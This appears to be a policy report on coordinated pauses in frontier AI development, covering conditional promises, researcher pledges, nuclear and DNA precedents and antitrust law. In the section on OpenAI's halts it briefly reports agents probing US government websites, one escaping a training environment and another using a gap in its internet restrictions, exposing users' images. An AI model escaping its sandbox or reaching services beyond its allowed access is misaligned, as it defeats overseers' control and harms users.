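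The two conditional promises in version 3.0 leave a gap. Suppose three developers are about level, with Anthropic and one competitor careful and the other competitor careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second does not apply because the careless competitor cannot make a strong argument for safety. The policy therefore requires no delay in a close race with a careless rival, which is when a joint pause would be most useful.

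Anthropic has since softened the wording a little. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit (Anthropic, 2026, notes on version 3.1). By July, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix did not cover. But rivals can't rely on Anthropic to pause just because it is free to, and Anthropic says it had that freedom all along.

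After the February change, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Others asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Frameworks like Anthropic's had also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

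Anthropic says the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it never had to choose between the old commitment and its position in the race. It withdrew the promise once keeping it looked likely to weaken its competitive position. A rival should consider that when judging the June statement. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop alone, which is much harder than stopping alongside others, so a firm that backed out of the first promise might still keep the second.

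The procedure for changing the policy is a more practical weakness. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects much of the board. The company does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so a rival that had paused in reliance on Anthropic's promise might get no warning that the promise was ending. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a state to give three months' notice before leaving. Any company could add a similar notice period to its own policy without outside approval.

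### Which rivals, what pause and whose judgement

"At or near the frontier" could mean three companies or ten. Most of the thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source projects that also work on AI are nowhere near the frontier, so Fudan University's objection that no pause could cover them all sets too high a bar. But the companies would still have to decide which developers count, and each has an interest in the outcome. A developer that would rather not pause can insist on a long list of rivals, because a longer list is more likely to include an E.

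A threshold based on training compute would be less open to such manoeuvres. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that treaty proposals would begin regulating models at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. A list of named companies, revised every six months, may be simpler while so few are at the frontier. The list would have to include Chinese developers to meet Amodei's December condition, and the June essay also called for well-resourced developers in multiple countries to take part.

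The promises also leave unclear what other developers would have to do. The June statement treats slowing down and pausing as alternatives, so a company that cut its research compute by a tenth could claim to have met the condition. Anthropic could reply with an equally small cut. The condition in Version 3.0 is a strong argument for safety, which a rival could have without pausing at all. A developer could make its promise clear by naming the restriction it wants from others, such as a 15 per cent compute cap, and promising to adopt the same one.

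For now, each company would judge for itself whether its rivals had met the condition. Anthropic writes that it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies and will have to use its best judgement. Irving argues that a conditional pause is not strictly easier to get than an unconditional one, partly because of this uncertainty. A company can stop its own training without guessing at its rivals' intentions, but if it promises to pause when others do, it must act on ambiguous evidence about those intentions, which companies tend not to do.

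Mistakes are also more likely when each developer judges the others separately. Suppose that four developers all pause honestly, that each will keep pausing only if it believes the other three are doing so, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of correctly recognising any one rival's pause. If errors are independent, the chance that all twelve judgements are right is 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, so the pause will probably collapse even though nobody has cheated. A single judge trusted by all four would need to make only four correct judgements, and would succeed about 66 per cent of the time.

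The companies are also poor candidates for the job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of government AI safety institutes would audit models and could order a pause. Until governments agree to something like that, rivals could at least jointly choose one examiner, as they would in a mutual auditor arrangement.

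### A pledge by researchers instead of companies

Researchers might promise to pause even if their companies won't. Under a proposal from May 2026, individual researchers would promise to stop capabilities research for a fixed number of months once enough of their peers across the frontier companies had made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal follows the example of biologists who halted their own work towards mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

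The plan would begin with a survey of what researchers would accept. A website would then collect pledges and publish a count for each company, with the company names disguised, for example 27 at one, 98 at another and 125 at a third. Signatories could see the trigger approaching and prepare. Even if the pledges never reached the trigger, the public would learn how many researchers were willing to risk something to slow the race.

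A single total across all companies would be a bad trigger. With the counts above, a threshold of 250 would be met, and the walkout would remove 125 researchers from one company but only 27 from another. If the companies were of similar size, this would mostly give the second company the lead. Researchers who fear helping a rival would want the trigger to require a minimum share of the research staff at each company. Under that rule, one company whose staff refused could block the walkout, as E did. The suggested list had seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the proposal left open whether Western researchers would take part without the Chinese ones.

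Anonymity protects the signatories but makes the count harder to trust. The website must confirm that each pledge comes from a real employee, but every method the proposal considers for checking a work email address carries some risk. If the check is too loose, a company could fake pledges from its own staff, set off the walkout and keep working while its rivals lost people. Real signatories can also stay at work during the walkout, since nobody will know they pledged. Those who do leave reveal themselves to their employers without knowing how many others will follow.

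They could then lose their jobs. Many researchers in the United States could also lose their right to stay, because a worker on an H-1B visa who loses a job has 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face attention from the state as well as from their employers. A contract among companies spreads the losses from a pause over shareholders, whereas the pledge puts individual employees at risk. This probably explains much of why the pledge remained a proposal, while well over a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* two months later, in July, since that statement required nothing of them.

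A walkout would also achieve less with each new generation of models. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, though people still chose the research problems. Once models can choose those too, a company could carry on without most of its researchers.

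## Steps taken alone and pauses kept in parallel

A developer that doesn't want to wait for its rivals' promises can take a small step toward a pause by itself and see whether they follow. If they do, it can risk a bigger one. The United States and the Soviet Union twice held back their nuclear testing in roughly this way. OpenAI and Anthropic took some first steps of their own in the second half of 2026.

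### Osgood's rules

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, worked out the method during the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. Its main rules are:

- Announce each step in advance, say that it belongs to a policy of reducing tension, and invite the other side to reply with a step of its own.
- Carry out the step on the announced date, even if the other side has promised nothing.
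- Choose steps that the other side can check for itself.
- Keep enough strength to hit back, so that no single step is disastrous if the other side exploits it.
- Continue with small steps for a while even without a reply, but take larger risks only after getting one.

One purpose of the first step is to learn how likely the rival is to match later ones. Suppose developer A gains 1 for each day both hold back, loses 1.5 for each day it holds back alone, and thinks the rival is 50 per cent likely to match it. A 60-day pause then has an expected value of 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 90 = −15, so A won't start one. But suppose A first pauses for 14 days and continues for another 60 only if the rival matches it, and that a match would make A 90 per cent sure the rival will match the longer pause too. The 60-day pause would then be worth 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 90 = 45, and the whole plan would be worth 0.5 × (14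 + 45) − 0.5 × 21 = 19.

The plan fails if a rival that intends to cheat would also match the first step, because A would learn nothing from the match and a 60-day pause would still not be worth the risk. The first step therefore has to be a big enough sacrifice to deter an insincere rival from matching it, but no bigger than A can bear.

Svenn Lindskold, another psychologist, reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1978 and found support for most of Osgood's rules. But people playing for small stakes in a laboratory have much less to fear from a cheat than governments do.

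### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced what followed in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). On 11 June, the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the Americans then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's UN delegation. On 15 June, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country would stop producing strategic bombers. On 20 June, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. The exchange had already slowed by the time Kennedy was assassinated in November.

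Etzioni thought that the early gestures had reduced tension enough to make serious negotiation possible. But each side gave up little by making them. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and had no urgent need for another, and the Soviet Union would probably have phased out its bombers anyway. The two sides had also been discussing a hotline and a test ban before the speech, in which Kennedy announced new talks on the ban. The missile crisis had frightened both of them, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Kennedy's step may only have sped up agreements that both sides already wanted. Speeding up an agreement would still be useful to AI companies whose leaders all say they want to slow down.

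### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

An earlier pause in testing had lasted almost three years without a treaty. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. The Americans were about to start their own series and went ahead with it. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union did too, starting on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer.

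All three hurried to test what they could before the deadline. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the last seven weeks. The Soviet Union tested twice after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it anyway. If he had followed a grim trigger strategy, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

By the end of 1959, the governments had made quite different promises:

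| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Free to resume from 1 January 1960, but will announce it first |
| Britain | Will not test while the Geneva talks remain useful |
| Soviet Union | Will not resume unless the Western powers do |
| France | No promise |

On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing because the talks were going badly, but it did not do so. France exploded its first nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara on 13 February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Like developer E in the earlier example, France had never paused. It had broken no promise, but the Soviet Union had promised not to test only as long as the Western powers didn't, and France belonged to NATO. The Soviet Union still held back for eighteen months after the first French test.

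On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests and the tension over Berlin. The first explosion came two days later. More than 50 others followed in about two months, including the largest in history, at around 50 megatons. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design that bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Khrushchev had told the weapons scientists on 10 July to expect tests in the autumn, and Sakharov objected then. For at least seven weeks, then, the Soviet Union was preparing to test while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva.

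The United States carried out an underground test on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test. It did not resume atmospheric testing until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had. The Soviet explosions were easy to detect, but detecting them did not make the United States ready to respond in kind. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a pause requires a monthly discount factor of at least 0.25 if punishment begins after half a month, and at least about 0.92 if it begins after eight months.

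When Kennedy announced the new atmospheric tests in March 1962, he promised "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected stopping while staying ready to start again, arguing that the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

An AI developer would have the same difficulty, and it would be worse the more sincerely the developer paused. If it moves its researchers to safety work and commits its chips to customers, it may need weeks or months to get back to full speed. A rival that keeps its data prepared and its training team together can start the next morning. Rivals could reduce this difference by agreeing on what preparation they may do, or by requiring notice before anyone resumes. Eisenhower had promised to give notice, but the Soviet Union gave only two days' notice.

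The moratorium also left room for experiments that were close to weapons tests. Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, secretly carried out a few dozen that each released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive. The government did not count these as weapons tests. A halt to large AI training runs similarly leaves room for small ones.

Still, the three powers went about 34 months without a weapons test, despite the shooting down of an American spy plane and the collapse of a summit. A much shorter pause would be valuable in AI at its present speed of development.

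### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 to 1975

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can multiply inside bacteria. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments and still ruled out a few. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause.

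A biologist had little to gain by secretly breaking the pause. Scientists build careers by publishing, and publishing an experiment covered by the pause would have exposed the violation. Most of the laboratories also depended on public grants, and the letter had asked the National Institutes of Health, a major funder, to draw up guidelines. The pause covered only a small part of the field, so researchers had plenty of other work, and they knew that scientists would meet within months to reconsider it. The people who asked for the pause were also giving something up. Berg had already postponed one of his own experiments, which would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

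Commercial competition had hardly begun at the time of the pause. By 1977, several teams were racing to clone the insulin gene, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified, which broke the rules that had followed the pause.

AI developers are much more like the insulin teams. A company can profit from a secretly trained model without publishing anything, because the model can write code and do research internally. The developers could still copy the narrow scope and the early review date, which make a pause easier to join.

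### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the first halt came in July, after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the second came in September.

In the first halt, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, but smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that this was not a pause on all research, training or products.

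The break-in was only one reason for the first halt. OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability, which it confirmed on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at that level. OpenAI was therefore partly keeping an earlier commitment when it first paused. Under its new procedures, staff must also pause a training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

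The second halt came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed it again on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes their statement that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", and links the halt to an agent's escape from a training environment. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), another agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to reach public chatbot services, which exposed users' images.

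Neither halt was much like the steps Osgood had in mind. OpenAI was repairing its own safeguards, and in September it said it would resume once it was confident in them, whatever its rivals were doing. Altman did write in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards and that OpenAI would act alone in the meantime. Pachocki told reporters that it was important to start building tools to coordinate such pacing across companies and countries. That invited cooperation but didn't ask anyone for a specific response. Anthropic replied that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

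### Anthropic's experiments

By 30 November, Anthropic had changed its mind. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, which Amodei described as a way to hold the company to a higher standard of safety.

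Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until the company improves the classifiers that detect misuse. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, where dozens had already moved. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

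| Step | Cost to the company | What outsiders can see | How easily the company can reverse it | Response from rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first halt | Two weeks without some training, longer for the largest run; new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it covers | Mainly OpenAI's own account | Easily; most of it was temporary from the start | Anthropic said it did not need to slow down |
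| OpenAI's second halt | A "real competitive cost", without a figure | Mainly OpenAI's own account | Whenever OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards | Anthropic delayed a run two months later, for its own reasons |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Two weeks without a new model's help in capabilities research | Almost nothing without access inside the company | At any time | OpenAI called for shared limits the same day |
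| Anthropic's six-week delay | At least six weeks before pretraining starts | Perhaps a later release | It can start early, but cannot recover time already lost | The same |
| Anthropic's release pause | Sales of new models | Whether new models appear | At any time | The same |

The delay looks like the most convincing of Anthropic's steps, because Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But by the AI Futures Project's estimate, it gains only two or three days, and the 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the period Amodei wants the law to require. The release pause is the easiest step for outsiders to check, but it does not restrict what the company does with new models internally.

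Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading afterwards. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have liked the proposed law, but the rise gives a rival no reason to think Anthropic had made a painful sacrifice.

OpenAI's essay, published within hours, came closest to a reply. Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would loosen as safety methods improved. They wanted companies to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that the essay does not specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. The essay pointed to the halt OpenAI had already made in September. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had reported that Altman took employees through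 three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree would be hard.

Amodei expects rivals to follow Anthropic partly because they compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may well spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing safety research, but it seems less likely to spread pauses, since a rival would lose weeks of training and some researchers would rather work where training continues.

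### The White House accord

On 29 September, between OpenAI's second halt and Anthropic's steps, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it creates no legally binding rules. Neither article reports any duty to pause after a dangerous test result or when another signatory stops.

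webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the signatories left open the possibility of turning the accord into law later. Amodei also credits it with advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Those could help to check a future pause. But the signatories gave up little by signing, and could withdraw without legal consequences. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

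### Sacks's challenge

On 12 September, David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture "or an election-season psyop", meaning political manipulation. OpenAI had already stopped some training that summer, and it did so again two weeks after the dare. Anthropic took eleven weeks to announce its delay.

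Sacks could fairly reply that these steps were small, and that OpenAI stopped because its own safeguards failed. Both companies also kept asking for rules that would bind their competitors. But a sincere company with so short a lead would probably also take only small steps.

Altman and Brockman argue that common standards are needed so that more careful companies do not fall behind. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about the danger. He said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause". Amodei also rejects Sacks's view that liability could replace regulation. He says that AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, but that this is not enough to ensure safety,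 in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

Mowshowitz is closer to Sacks in objecting that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing to stay ahead. He notes that Amodei himself admits a company can influence the others without being first. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead to slow the race and still have influence.

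Osgood's rules suggest a better test than the dare, because they would also require something of the other companies. Anthropic could promise to lengthen its wait from 14 days to 30 once one named rival adopts a 14-day wait that outsiders can check, and to 60 once three have done so. Its rivals would then know what they could gain by adopting such a wait, and Anthropic would risk only two weeks at a time until they did.

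## Whether competition law allows rivals to agree

If Anthropic promised to lengthen its waiting period once its rivals adopted one, it would be inviting them to delay products together. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) exists largely to prevent such deals. If chipmakers agreed to develop nothing new for six months, they would save on research while customers kept paying for old chips. An agreement to pause AI development would have the same form, whatever its purpose.

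### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. American courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning that the defendants can't justify the agreement once a plaintiff proves it existed. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might put a coordinated pause in this category because it would be an agreed limit on output.

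He relies on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits outright. The Court instead applied the rule of reason to the NCAA's cap on televised college football games, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the cap. AI companies would struggle to use that exception, since they have sold models for years without agreeing on a pace.

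An older case resembles a pause more closely. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution, and the carmakers settled. The alleged agreement slowed research, as an AI pause would, but it made the public less safe.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to consider safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court said that defendants who wanted an exception for important social aims should ask Congress.

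Developers could make some arguments in their defense. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. Judges also tend to condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well. In *United States v. Brown University* (1993), a federal appeals court let the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defend an agreement on student aid partly by its social benefits. But MIT is a charity, and an agreement among AI developers might also save them money.

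A company's lawyers would worry about an antitrust lawsuit even if they expected to win it. Suppose a jury found that an illegal pause had cost 50 million subscribers $2 each. The $100 million in damages would be tripled to $300 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay all of it. Courts also generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, so companies that signed a pause agreement with financial penalties could be sued over it and still be unable to collect the penalties from a company that broke it.

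### From separate decisions to a binding agreement

A company that decides by itself to pause runs almost no antitrust risk, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement. The same applies to OpenAI's two halts and Anthropic's delayed training run, if neither company arranged them with a rival.

Rivals may also copy what a company announces. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement. The risk that a court will find one grows when the company asks its rivals for a response. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients and asking them to impose restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors mostly complied, and the Court inferred an agreement without evidence that they had spoken to one another.

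Even an offer that nobody accepts can be illegal. In 2006, the coupon printer Valassis settled Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had used a call with stock analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. Osgood's method could create the same legal risk, because each step invites rivals to reciprocate. "We will wait 14 days" is legally safer than "we will wait 30 days if Google waits 14", but the second is more likely to start a joint pause.

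Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over public statements of this kind. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in California on 18 September, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and argue that the companies made the agreement entirely in public. They cite no internal documents and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

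The plaintiffs' evidence of a pause looks weak, since the chief executives endorsed slowing down without agreeing on what "slow" meant. Competitors may also lobby together for a law, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). The plaintiffs' stronger evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirming that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They also cite Amodei's remark that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The complaint may make companies more reluctant to ask publicly what the law allows.

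Shared safety standards are usually lawful, but rivals can abuse them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel companies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with 230 recruits to keep plastic electrical conduit out of its model code. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the companies stand, even though they argued that plastic was a fire hazard. For AI, the legal risk depends partly on what the standard limits. If models must pass a hacking test before release, each company can still meet that requirement as fast as it is able. A compute cap or a limit on log-perplexity restricts development directly, so a court could more easily see it as a limit on output.

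A common auditor carries more risk. Felstead considers the mutual-auditor version of coordinated pausing more defensible than a pact among the companies, because each developer signs its own contract with the auditor. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, and a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement among the developers. The auditor could reduce the risk by only publishing results and letting each developer decide whether to pause, but then no developer would have to.

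A binding agreement to stop carries the most legal risk. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause effective, and that each also helps a plaintiff prove an agreement and its terms.

#### Information that rivals may not share

Competitors can break the law by exchanging information, even if they never agree to pause. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes gave each other recent prices on request, and the Supreme Court found this illegal because it stabilised prices. AI developers checking on a pause might want to see each other's training schedules, chip orders and unreleased test results. A company could use this information to work out that no rival could launch a better model before spring, and raise its prices until then.

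Publishing test results carries less legal risk than sharing them privately with rivals, because customers can use them too. An auditor could also check the confidential records and tell rivals only whether a company had kept to the terms. That would remove most of the legal risk of exchanging information, but the agreement to pause would be as open to legal challenge as before.

Developers already exchange some safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes a sharing arrangement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but notes that few details are public. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that American companies were not working together to stop Chinese developers from distilling their models, although all the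 American companies would benefit. If legal uncertainty discourages that kind of cooperation, it will discourage an agreement to pause much more.

### Ways to get permission

Altman's view that OpenAI can act on safety without waiting for an antitrust exemption is compatible with Amodei's view that some coordination needs government support. OpenAI can bring in evaluators without anyone else's agreement, but a joint limit on the pace of development requires rivals to agree.

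A friendly White House is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump would therefore not protect a pause, even if it had mentioned one. Developers have three better routes:

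| Route | What it gives developers | Who could still sue | What the government takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department says it does not currently intend to sue | Customers, rivals, states, and the department if it changes its mind | One review of the terms |
| Exemption by statute | Legal protection for the conduct that Congress describes | Anyone, if the companies go further than the statute allows | The outer limits, and perhaps supervision |
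| Legal duty to pause | Companies obey a law instead of making an agreement | Hardly anyone, over the pause itself | Most or all of the six jobs |

#### A letter or guidelines

A business review letter from the Justice Department would involve the least central authority, because the developers would still set the trigger, check on one another and decide when to restart. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions, and the two agencies can publish general guidelines. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, told them that collaboration in AI can promote competition. Felstead wants any new guidelines to say when a court should weigh the effects of a pause instead of condemning it outright.

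Antitrust specialists seem to prefer this route. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a small survey of experts by a business lobby, found that most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One wanted requests for letters answered promptly, and another wished for more confidence in the current agencies. A third warned that *Professional Engineers* may bar the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that accepting one such benefit would lead to claims for many others. A letter on a pause might therefore rest on a justification that a court would later reject.

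#### An exemption

Only Congress can protect developers from private lawsuits. It gave joint research ventures similar protection in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason and exempts registered ventures from triple damages. A Lawfare article by Felstead proposes a safety exemption modelled on the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. An exemption would also let courts enforce an agreement to pause and punish a developer that broke it.

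The proposals of 2026 differed in scope. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, backed a bill with a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing threat information (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). That could help companies share information about attacks, but not agree to stop training. In the autumn, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Even with Democrats in control of Congress from January, supporters would need the president's signature or two thirds of both houses to pass an exemption into law.

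#### A duty

Felstead calls a legal duty to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but also the least likely to come soon. The Supreme Court accepted a legally imposed output limit in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme to restrict raisin sales. The growers had asked for the programme, but the state imposed it. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would also be imposed by law.

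It also gives up the most independence. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three bodies that AI leaders proposed. Amodei wanted one like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the first day to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, like the one that polices American stockbrokers. Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

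Hassabis's version would leave developers with the most say over the rules, and it has a useful precedent. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to commission rates that exchanges had fixed under the SEC's supervision. The exchanges' common trading pause of 2010 carried little antitrust risk for much the same reason. Before AI developers could rely on this precedent, Congress would have to create a comparable regulator for AI.

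### European law

A pause agreed in California could also break European Union law if it affected European customers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement.

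EU law has a more explicit exception than American law. An agreement can be legal if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. A regulation on joint research, which Felstead quotes, is based on the assumption that consumers will gain from more research and quicker launches, so it offers little support for a pause. But in 1999 the Commission allowed the makers of most of Europe's washing machines to stop producing the least efficient ones, partly because of the environmental benefits. A pause would be harder to justify, because people who bought the more efficient machines also saved money on electricity.

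### Would a legal pause protect the leaders?

Three days after Amodei's September essay, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving a personal opinion. He thought the companies wanted barriers to protect them from challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) likewise called the request for an exemption a ruse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared safety rules written by leading AI companies to drug companies designing an approval process too expensive for generic drug makers.

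It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive for a joint pause, even if AI is as dangerous as the companies say. Developers do much of their capabilities research to avoid falling behind. If a compute cap made them all cut this research equally, none would lose ground to the others, and all could sell their spare computing capacity or buy fewer chips. The leading companies might therefore profit from a joint pause even if their models were harmless.

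Anthropic replied, in a post reproduced by The Code, that it tries to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. It points out that California's Senate Bill 53 exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, and that the pacing Anthropic prefers would restrict only the very best models. This answers the comparison with generic drugs fairly well, since a company that is catching up would face no new barrier.

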